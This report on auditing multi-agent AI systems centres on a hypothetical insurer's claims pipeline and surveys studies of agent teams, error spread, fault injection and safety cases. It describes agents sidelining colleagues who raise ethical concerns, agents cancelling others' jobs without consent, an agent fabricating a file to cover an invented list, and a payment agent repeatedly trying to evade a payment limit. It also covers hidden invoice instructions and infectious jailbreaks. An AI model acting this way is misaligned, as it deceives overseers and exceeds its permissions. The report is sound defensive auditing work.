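A group of services can also pursue a goal that nobody chose, as in the earlier case of four services retrained every month on total payouts. Experiments have begun to measure how teams of AI agents behave together, but an auditor can look for this problem in advance by finding out what each developer rewards its service for.

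## Experiments with chains and teams of AI services

Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have given the same job to a single AI agent and to a team of agents, usually built on the same model. The teams often behave worse, so good behaviour doesn't always carry over from single agents to teams. The difference varies a great deal with the model and the task.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten asked for a consulting proposal on a problem that, according to US regulators, a real company had solved illegally, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. The other two asked for software. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because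 single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics marks. With refusals excluded, the consulting teams still scored 2.27 points lower on ethics on a seven-point scale. Human raters who marked 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because managers split the work into narrow pieces, and ethical constraints that they didn't write into a piece tended to disappear. Some consulting agents raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped including them in the conversation.

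Better training of the individual model closed the gap on only some tasks. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it stayed at 0.14 on one software task, a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. That isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

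### A sepsis classifier on a budget

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to explain and close the gap. In their main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 labelled patient records, and the researchers tested each finished program on another 100, which included 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The researchers instructed the agents to write a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average.

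No program can both stay within the budget and catch 95% of the sepsis cases. The budget pays for treating 14 of the 100 patients, so a program that stays within it catches at most half of the cases. Catching 95% requires treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

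The single agent wrote the whole program. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the program into eight modules, one for each coder, and the coders couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

| Model | Team's safety score relative to a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
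| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

A low safety score doesn't mean the program is broken. The teams' programs generally cost less to run, and a hospital with only $1,000 per patient might prefer them. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it shows how the model makes the trade-off when it is given the whole problem. The trade-off changed by a worrying amount even though the model and both goals stayed the same.

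### Why nobody checked the whole program

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. To look for it, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real patient records, whether any agent saw it missing sepsis cases, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

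With Mythos Preview, a team of nine was less likely than a single agent to do each of these things. The coders mostly kept to the task the manager had given them. That is usually what people want from an agent, but here it left no one on the team responsible for missed sepsis cases.

The gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points across the five models. It fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused it, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but not the behaviours. Something else may have made some runs both more careful and safer.

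They also tried to repair the teams. The table gives the points that each change added to the plain team's safety score.

| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54 | +16 | −3 |
| Written safety specification | +54 | +16 | +7 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 |
| Specification and safety lead | +84 | +29 | +36 |
| One agent instead of a team | +59 | +36 | +35 |

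The group chat gave agents a place to mention a problem without making any of them responsible for looking for one. Mythos Preview used it well, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Review by extra agents, the other coders or the manager was also unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably because a reviewer approves or rejects one module, while the missed cases show up only when all eight modules run together. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

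The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead made the teams test the whole program and fix the problems they found. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected how often anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules. Using both was the most reliable remedy, including in the worst tenth of runs, probably because they worked in different ways. In the claims system, the equivalent of a safety lead would be somebody responsible for each claim from upload to final letter who can change any of the four services.

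### Other tasks, other rankings

The second software task was to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation. The most viewed articles were mostly false, so safety and popularity conflicted again. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here, at 3 points. The other four models lost between 12 and 17 points.

Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of this gap. Testing, noticing and fixing account for only 16% of it, which is not statistically significant. The specification and safety lead were still the best remedy overall, but left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind a single agent. Something the study didn't identify must cause most of the difference on this task.

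The consulting tasks compared a single agent with teams of 11 or 12 agents. Opus 4.1 teams had scored almost as well as the single agent on sepsis, but they scored clearly lower here. When the instructions put business first, Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower than the single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the other models had smaller gaps. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's. Some of the comparisons are unreliable because the scores exclude runs that produced no proposal. For single Sonnet 4.6 agents with business-first instructions, as many as 124 of 150 runs were excluded.

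All the models in the study are Claude models, and each team used only one model. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, with goals that conflict by design, so the results don't measure how often ordinary teams go wrong. But in these experiments, an auditor couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's score, or from the same model's results as a team on a different task.

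### Agents that serve different people

The agents in the sepsis team shared the same goals, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent serves a different person and all of them draw on one resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the study compared a coordinator, a single agent that handles everybody's requests, with teams whose agents could message each other. Each request is easy for a current model, so differences between the coordinator and the teams should come from coordination.

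| Setting and measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code: value merged before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar, with medical facts arriving in pieces: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |

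In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an auditor who looked only at the group's total score would have rewarded it.

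In 57% of the clinic cases that Opus 5 teams missed when facts arrived in pieces, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact by its last action but didn't act on them. Across all the clinic scenarios run both with and without messaging between agents, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messaging and 70% with it. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often checked out before the message arrived.

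The remedies were also specific to each task. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control of checkout did almost nothing for group orders. In group orders, a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for running them again without the check. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Bad instructions therefore caused much of the teams' shortfall, but the coordinator didn't get the clearer ones, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better.

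A coordinator isn't always possible, since people may not want one agent to handle everyone's private requests. Testing teams without a coordinator takes many tokens, about 3.4 billion for one pass through 74 of the scenarios with an Opus 5 team.

Copies of one model can do worse as a group because they make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to choose between two services without seeing each other's choices. They could complete eight jobs only if some agents chose each service. When all nine responded to the same news by choosing the same service, they completed fewer jobs than they would have by choosing at random with well-chosen odds. Each agent's choice was reasonable, so a test of one agent would have found nothing wrong.

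### Changing the order of the services

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the agents the same and changed only how they were connected. Four agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, judged 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 orders with two models and eight orders with a third.

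| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (8 orders) | 71.5% | 93.0% |

(These figures come from the paper's full results; its main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models.) Approval rates tended to be low when the risk manager went first and high when the data scientist did. The roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone, so testing them separately would have revealed little of this range.

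The researchers also had the four agents judge each application separately and a fifth agent combine their answers, so that order couldn't affect the result. With this setup, the small model approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger Llama model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

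Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on model size, but their results don't support the claim about size. The larger Llama model cut the range from 59 points to 22 and avoided the worst failure of the combined vote. The disadvantage of larger models was that later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost nothing. The models are old, and the study covers only one task. Still, an insurer that moves its fraud scorer ahead of its policy checker should test the system again, even if neither service has changed.

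### How errors spread along a chain

A later service can stop an error only if it can detect it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains in which each agent received only the text written by the agent before it, with no source documents. The chance of an error escaping rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last, where the error looked like any other statement in a finished report.

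Wrong data in an agent's memory does much less harm when the agent has other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in an agent's memory. The rate of wrong answers rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another record or an image did. The insurer could therefore give the payment agent the original invoice as well as the document reader's total, though the invoice might also contain hidden instructions.

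A model that notices an error may still fail to correct it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had models answer hard questions and then revise their answers, either alone or after a debate among three copies. In the debates, models changed 1% to 21% of their answers between rounds. Across both methods, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong.

That sounds worse than it is, because replacing one wrong answer with another does no further damage to accuracy. The final scores were mixed:

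| Model and questions | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 42.0% | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama started from similar scores, but debate helped GPT-4.1 about as much as it hurt Llama, so the starting score didn't predict the effect of debate. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of the changed answers were right to begin with, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's nine-point loss. The models are from 2024 and 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so current ones may correct themselves more often.

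Measurements of this kind can go wrong when the agents discuss each other's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which three agents planned a trip and one had the wrong destination. The automatic judge had counted some reports of an error as new errors. Such a judge would mark down a policy checker for writing "the reader's total of £4,400 doesn't match the invoice", even though reporting such errors is the checker's job.

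### When tests of the parts predict the result

The most systematic comparison gives some support to separate testing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The last two columns of the table give the change relative to the single agent's score.

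| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and a third combines the findings. A single agent can craft an item in Minecraft in three short steps, but teams split those steps between agents and used their budget on messages.

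Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and the coordination overhead remains. The single agent's score is therefore useful for predicting when a team won't help, although the office tasks are an exception. The score is less useful below 45%, because results there range from a large gain to a large loss depending on the task and the kind of team.

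The paper also reports that teams with no cross-checking amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. Teams with no cross-checking failed 63% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed.

A service also has to be scored on the kind of work it will do, because its error rate can vary between tasks. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), GPT-4o, as the planning agent, introduced errors in 11% of cases on one set of questions and 40% on another.

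Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, came closest to predicting a whole system from measurements of its parts. They didn't measure how often each agent was right. They changed an agent's input and measured how much its output changed. If x is the size of the change, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of error, the model for one agent is

$$x_{\text{out}} = M\,x_{\text{in}}$$

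where M is a table of numbers estimated from experiments. A second table describes how the outputs of earlier agents combine into the next agent's input. To predict the effect on the final answer, the method multiplies these tables along each path through the system and adds up the paths.

With one kind of error and one path, the shares of the error that each service passes on can be multiplied. If the policy checker passes on 90% of an error in the invoice total and the payment agent passes on half of what it receives, the final payment changes by 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the original error. A payment agent that checks the invoice itself would pass on a smaller share, and the insurer could see how much that check protects the system.

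Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. Its predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A regression that predicted the final effect directly had a correlation of 0.47. The method also identified agents that needed help, and giving those agents retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens.

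A good ranking doesn't give the insurer a failure rate, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves. They also measured each agent while it was working in the system, so the study doesn't show that a vendor could measure a service in isolation and get the same numbers. But an auditor can easily add this kind of test to a component audit by giving the policy checker some wrong totals along with the right ones and recording how many of the errors it passes on.

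## Auditing the connections between services

An integration audit examines the connections between components, or between a system and its surroundings. The insurer needs one because all four reports on its services can be accurate and still leave out what happens between the services.

| What the audit examines | What a service's own audit can show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | The document reader gets the date right | It writes 3 April as 03/04, and the policy checker takes that as 4 March |
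| Order of calls | The fraud scorer is accurate | The payment agent pays before the score arrives |
| Permissions passed along | The document reader can't make payments | The payment agent treats the word "approved", copied from an invoice, as a handler's approval |
| Failure signals | The document reader returns "unreadable" when it should | Other software turns "unreadable" into a blank, and the policy checker fills in today's date |
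| Human handover | The payment agent refers doubtful claims to a person | The handler gets 300 referrals a day and approves them all |
| Responsibility for the result | Every service meets its contract | Nobody has the job of checking that the driver got the right amount |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. It also describes a public experiment in 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them that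 it wasn't real.

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over information in fixed fields instead of free text, so that software can stop a claim with an empty field. This would catch a missing invoice total, but not a wrong one. They also recommend checking every sensitive action against the current authorisation and never accepting a message from another service as proof of approval.

### What aviation does, and how it failed on the 737 MAX

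*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace companies have audited integration since the 1960s. It lists three conditions that these audits meet: the auditor comes from outside, the procedure is traceable and follows a standard, and the tests take place at the level where the fault could occur, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system. One of the standards is ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE. The paper describes the audits as mandatory for all aircraft, but ARP4754B is guidance (ARP stands for Aerospace Recommended Practice).

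Their main example of failed integration is the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both investigations looked at MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. DW reported that investigators suspected it had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor.

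An international panel of regulators examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX. Its report, Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), includes recommendations on an integrated approach to development and certification. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) quotes the panel's finding that Boeing had not presented the system "as a complete and integrated function", and adds that the documentation was extensive and fragmented. Someone reading only one of the certification documents could have found nothing wrong with it.

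Davis and colleagues also blame the pilots' lack of training. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, however, said in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. It said that because crews faced several alarms at once, they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The insurer makes a similar assumption when it expects a claims handler to notice a wrong total. An integration audit should test that assumption with real handlers on a busy day.

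An earlier edition of ARP4754B, a standard for integration, already existed when the FAA certified the MAX, but it didn't prevent the crashes. *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes the regulators' investigation afterwards, which began with MCAS, the faulty function, but soon expanded to the whole flight control system and the way pilots interact with the aircraft.

### What a review of AI audits found

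Davis and colleagues searched for AI system audits that cover more than the model. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, which they sorted by where the integration takes place.

| Integration site | Example from the claims system | Who is usually involved |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one AI system | The upload page shrinks a photograph before the document reader's model receives it | Developers |
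| Between an AI system and its surroundings | Claims handlers decide how much weight to give a fraud score | Subject experts and users |
| Between AI systems | The document reader's total goes to the policy checker | Managers and policymakers |

One audit can cover all three sites. In the studies, the third site was usually a general-purpose model built into a more specialised system, and it was the hardest place to find anyone dealing with faults. Auditors mostly examined the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace problems between the model and the application.

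Of the 58 studies, 38 (65.5%) proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The studies assessed 33 qualities, most often technical performance, and Davis and colleagues identify only three as specific to integration. Six studies assessed compatibility (whether the parts work together, for example because they use matching software versions). Five assessed completeness (whether a process has everything it needs), and four assessed oversight (whether somebody has clear authority over decisions). One study claimed to audit systems for classifying skin cancer, but measured only the accuracy of their models.

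The studies also mostly don't meet aviation's first two conditions. Over half don't specify who the auditor is, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. They meet the third condition only because the review selected studies that cover more than the model.

The search ended in November 2024, before most of the current work on AI agents. It also required a word such as "audit" close to a word such as "AI", so it would have missed work by engineers who test connections without calling it auditing. So the review is good evidence that AI auditing had no settled practice for integration in 2024, but it doesn't show that nobody knew how to test integration. Software engineers have methods that auditors can borrow.

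### A test plan for the claims system

The insurer's auditor should start by mapping every message in the system, with its sender and recipient, the permission it carries and the person responsible for it. The map has to include the bank, the claims handlers, the model's supplier and the ordinary software. Reid and colleagues warn that customers may use their own AI agents, and a driver's agent would then be a fifth service that the insurer doesn't control. The map should also include unofficial copies. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that examine a company's best-behaved system and miss an internal version with broader permissions, such as a copy of the payment agent that staff use for testing but that can still access the real bank.

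Next, the auditor deliberately causes faults at the connections, a method called fault injection. Reid and colleagues suggest delayed replies, malformed messages, contradictory results and services that stop responding. The auditor then records whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, recovers from it or makes it worse.

Real faults can occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the auditor picks four connections and tries three settings for each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing uses far fewer by making sure only that every setting of one connection occurs at least once with every setting of every other. Nine tests are enough:

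| Test | Invoice total sent as | Policy approval | Fraud score | Bank's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2400 | Arrives once | Sent once | Arrives once |
| 2 | 2400 | Arrives twice | Revised later | Arrives twice |
| 3 | 2400 | Late | Late | Lost |
| 4 | 2400.00 | Arrives once | Revised later | Lost |
| 5 | 2400.00 | Arrives twice | Late | Arrives once |
| 6 | 2400.00 | Late | Sent once | Arrives twice |
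| 7 | £2,400 | Arrives once | Late | Arrives twice |
| 8 | £2,400 | Arrives twice | Sent once | Lost |
| 9 | £2,400 | Late | Revised later | Arrives once |

In every test, the system should either pay the driver £1,900 once or send the claim to a handler. Covering all pairs of settings, rather than all combinations, avoids more tests as the system grows. Thirteen connections with three settings each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 tests cover all the pairs.

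As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, the method assumes that only a few factors at a time trigger most failures, so the claims system could pass all nine tests and still pay a driver twice. Suppose the software discards a second approval if it is identical to the first. If a revised fraud score changes the file attached to the second approval, the software lets that approval through. The payment agent then looks for the bank's confirmation of the first payment. If that confirmation was lost, the agent pays another £1,900.

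This requires a repeated approval, a revised score and a lost confirmation together. Each pair occurs in the table (tests 2, 4 and 8), but no test has all three. The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, which this insurer could easily run.

Language models increase the number of runs needed because they can respond differently to the same input. If a combination causes a failure in 10% of runs, the auditor has to run it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The nine tests then become 261 runs, and the full 81 become 2,349. Settings that stop a claim early, such as an unreadable invoice, need separate tests because the test doesn't reach anything after that point.

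An auditor can test every combination of settings if there are few enough of them. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 ways of switching five parts of an AI agent on or off. On 100 questions, a small model scored 0.284 with one of the parts and 0.210 with all five. Several parts may each lower the score on their own, so the difference isn't necessarily due to an interaction. A statistical model without interactions fitted the 32 results better once the comparison penalised extra complexity. An auditor who finds a bad combination should therefore test its parts separately before attributing the problem to the connection between them.

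### People, attackers and live claims

For the human handovers, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the queue and comparing how many people catch under normal pressure with how many they catch when given enough time. If an insurer's claims handlers catch 90 of 100 planted errors when given enough time but only 60 under normal pressure, the 30 additional misses are due to workload. Extra training probably won't help much, and the insurer should send them fewer claims or hire more handlers.

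The auditor also needs a red team that attacks the whole system. The team should try to cause a wrong payment rather than a wrong field, because an attack can pass through several services that each behave acceptably. For example, the document reader might copy hidden instructions from an invoice into a notes field, which the policy checker ignores but the payment agent follows. Testers who attacked only the reader might count its output as correct because the total was right.

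No plan covers every combination, so the insurer also needs to monitor live claims. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every action and handover under a separate identity for each running copy of an agent. The insurer's software can then compare every payment with the claim, the approval and the payments already sent. A rule that blocks a second payment on the same claim would stop the £3,800 mistake even if nobody had foreseen the three faults that cause it, as long as it counts payments sent rather than payments confirmed.

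### Changes that are safe only one at a time

A system can also become unsafe through a series of approved changes. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own harness, the software around a model that holds its memory, instructions, skills and tools. In the paper's illustration, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Bob gets access to the new account only if both updates are made.

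For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three runs, and each update left it able to do its task. The table also shows how many failures remained after they added safeguards.

| Set of tests | Cases that qualified | Unsafe with both updates | Still unsafe with their monitor | Still unsafe with a check on every action |
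|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

They also found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined. Each update was safe on its own and in pairs, so pairwise testing would have missed all 18.

The percentages aren't reliable estimates of general rates. The AgentDojo cases combined 60 versions of one request to calculate a refund with ten pairs of updates, so a few bad pairs could account for most of the 22 failures. All the agents ran on Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025. But nobody designed the updates to cause harm, so the 43 pairwise failures are fairly good evidence that ordinary changes can interact badly.

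Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools, adding one tool creates 120 new combinations, counting at most one item of each kind. The monitor instead keeps a map of groups of items that might affect each other, based on past runs and a smaller language model's assessments. When an action involves every item in one of these groups, the monitor checks the action before allowing it. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

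These results probably overstate the monitor's performance somewhat, because its checks used the same safety criteria that Zhang and colleagues used to score the runs. An insurer would have to write its own criteria, and the monitor can't detect an interaction missing from its map. The reported results cover only the pairs, though the design allows for larger groups. For the claims system, the easiest precaution is to test each change together with the other changes made since the last integration audit, as well as against the version that passed.

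### Dividing the risk in a safety case

Someone has to combine all this evidence into a decision about whether to use the system. Several industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how AI developers could write one. Developers first list unacceptable outcomes and divide the system into subsystems, each of which may include AI models, software and people. They then estimate the risk that a subsystem causes one of those outcomes without meaningful help from the others, and separately estimate the risk from interactions between subsystems.

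If U means that some subsystem causes the outcome alone, and I means that an interaction causes it, the total risk is

$$P(U\text{ or }I)=1-[1-P(U)]\,[1-P(I\mid\text{not }U)]$$

Suppose the insurer puts the first risk at 0.4% and the second at 0.3%. The total is about 0.7%, so a safety case based only on the four service audits would leave out almost half of the risk.

Even the first risk is harder to calculate than it seems. Clymer and colleagues reject the simple formula for n independent subsystems with the same risk p, 1 − (1 − p)^n, partly because people react to failed attempts. Suppose the payment agent keeps trying to get round the £5,000 rule. Each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 19% chance that someone catches it, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. Over 100 attempts, the simple formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the insurer switches the agent off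 the first time it catches an attempt, the chance is

$$\frac{P(\text{succeeds})}{P(\text{succeeds})+P(\text{caught})}=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.19}=5\%$$

This still assumes that the agent learns nothing from failed attempts and that the attempts come one after another. If 100 copies of the agent each make one attempt at the same moment, the insurer has no time to react and the risk goes back up to 63%. That is one reason to assess interactions separately.

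Clymer and colleagues suggest three steps for assessing interactions: list the harmful strategies that work better for a group of subsystems, estimate whether the group could carry them out, and then judge whether it would. They focus on catastrophes, such as AI systems launching cyberattacks together, but one of their examples, the infectious jailbreak, would also apply to the insurer. This is an input that makes an AI system misbehave and pass the same input on to others. An invoice might do this if the document reader copied its hidden text into every later message. The insurer could argue that this risk is low if its services have different weaknesses, it restricts what they can send each other, and it can quickly cut off an affected service.

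The framework gives no established way of measuring the second risk, and even the tests become impractical with thousands of AI systems. The insurer's small system is easier to test. Running whole claims through it, injecting faults and attacking it from end to end all provide evidence about interactions, but none of these tests can produce a figure as precise as 0.3%.

### When suppliers withhold information

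The insurer can do much of this testing alone, but it may not be able to trace a failure to its cause. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in an AI supply chain usually sees and controls only its own part. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed, and a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies this as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. An audit of the finished chatbot would show the bad result but not which company should fix it.

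Making a model's weights public solves only part of this problem, because the filters and other software around the model can still be secret. In the scoping review, only about a quarter of the studies discussed how outside vendors were involved. One audit of a hiring company covered only a single product because the auditors couldn't get access to the rest.

The EU AI Act also distinguishes general-purpose AI models from the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Davis and colleagues write that building such a model into a product creates a general-purpose AI system, but the Act reserves that term for systems that can themselves serve a variety of purposes. If the insurer used its payment agent in the EU, the agent would probably be an ordinary AI system based on a general-purpose model.

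The distinction matters because the supplier's duties for the model don't cover what the insurer builds with it, and the insurer may lack the information to assess the model. It is also unclear how much a company can modify a model before taking on the supplier's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that no EU instrument explains how to combine risk assessments when agents in a chain come from different providers. Each provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of its own system, so every provider could complete its assessment without anyone assessing the whole chain.

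International guidance also doesn't fully settle who should test the connections between services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells companies that deploy several agents to test for behaviour that emerges between them, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. The insurer is therefore clearly responsible for testing its own agents together. But the guidance makes testing across deployments that share models or tools a shared responsibility, and each party can easily leave it to the others.

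The insurer's auditor can test everything that crosses the insurer's boundary, including messages to and from the supplier. An auditor that the supplier trusts can examine the model and confirm specific facts to the insurer without revealing the rest. If a failure depends on both sides, the two auditors need a common record of the claim, or one auditor needs access to both companies under confidentiality agreements. A regulator can require that access where the law allows it. Davis and colleagues note that regulators already have full access to audited systems under an international programme for medical devices, an industry that also has trade secrets.

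The insurer should settle these questions before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract should name who investigates a failure, which records each side keeps and how quickly the supplier must hand them over. It should also cover a sudden loss of service. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form. To test for such a loss, the insurer's auditor can cut off the model in the middle of a claim and check that the claim reaches a person.
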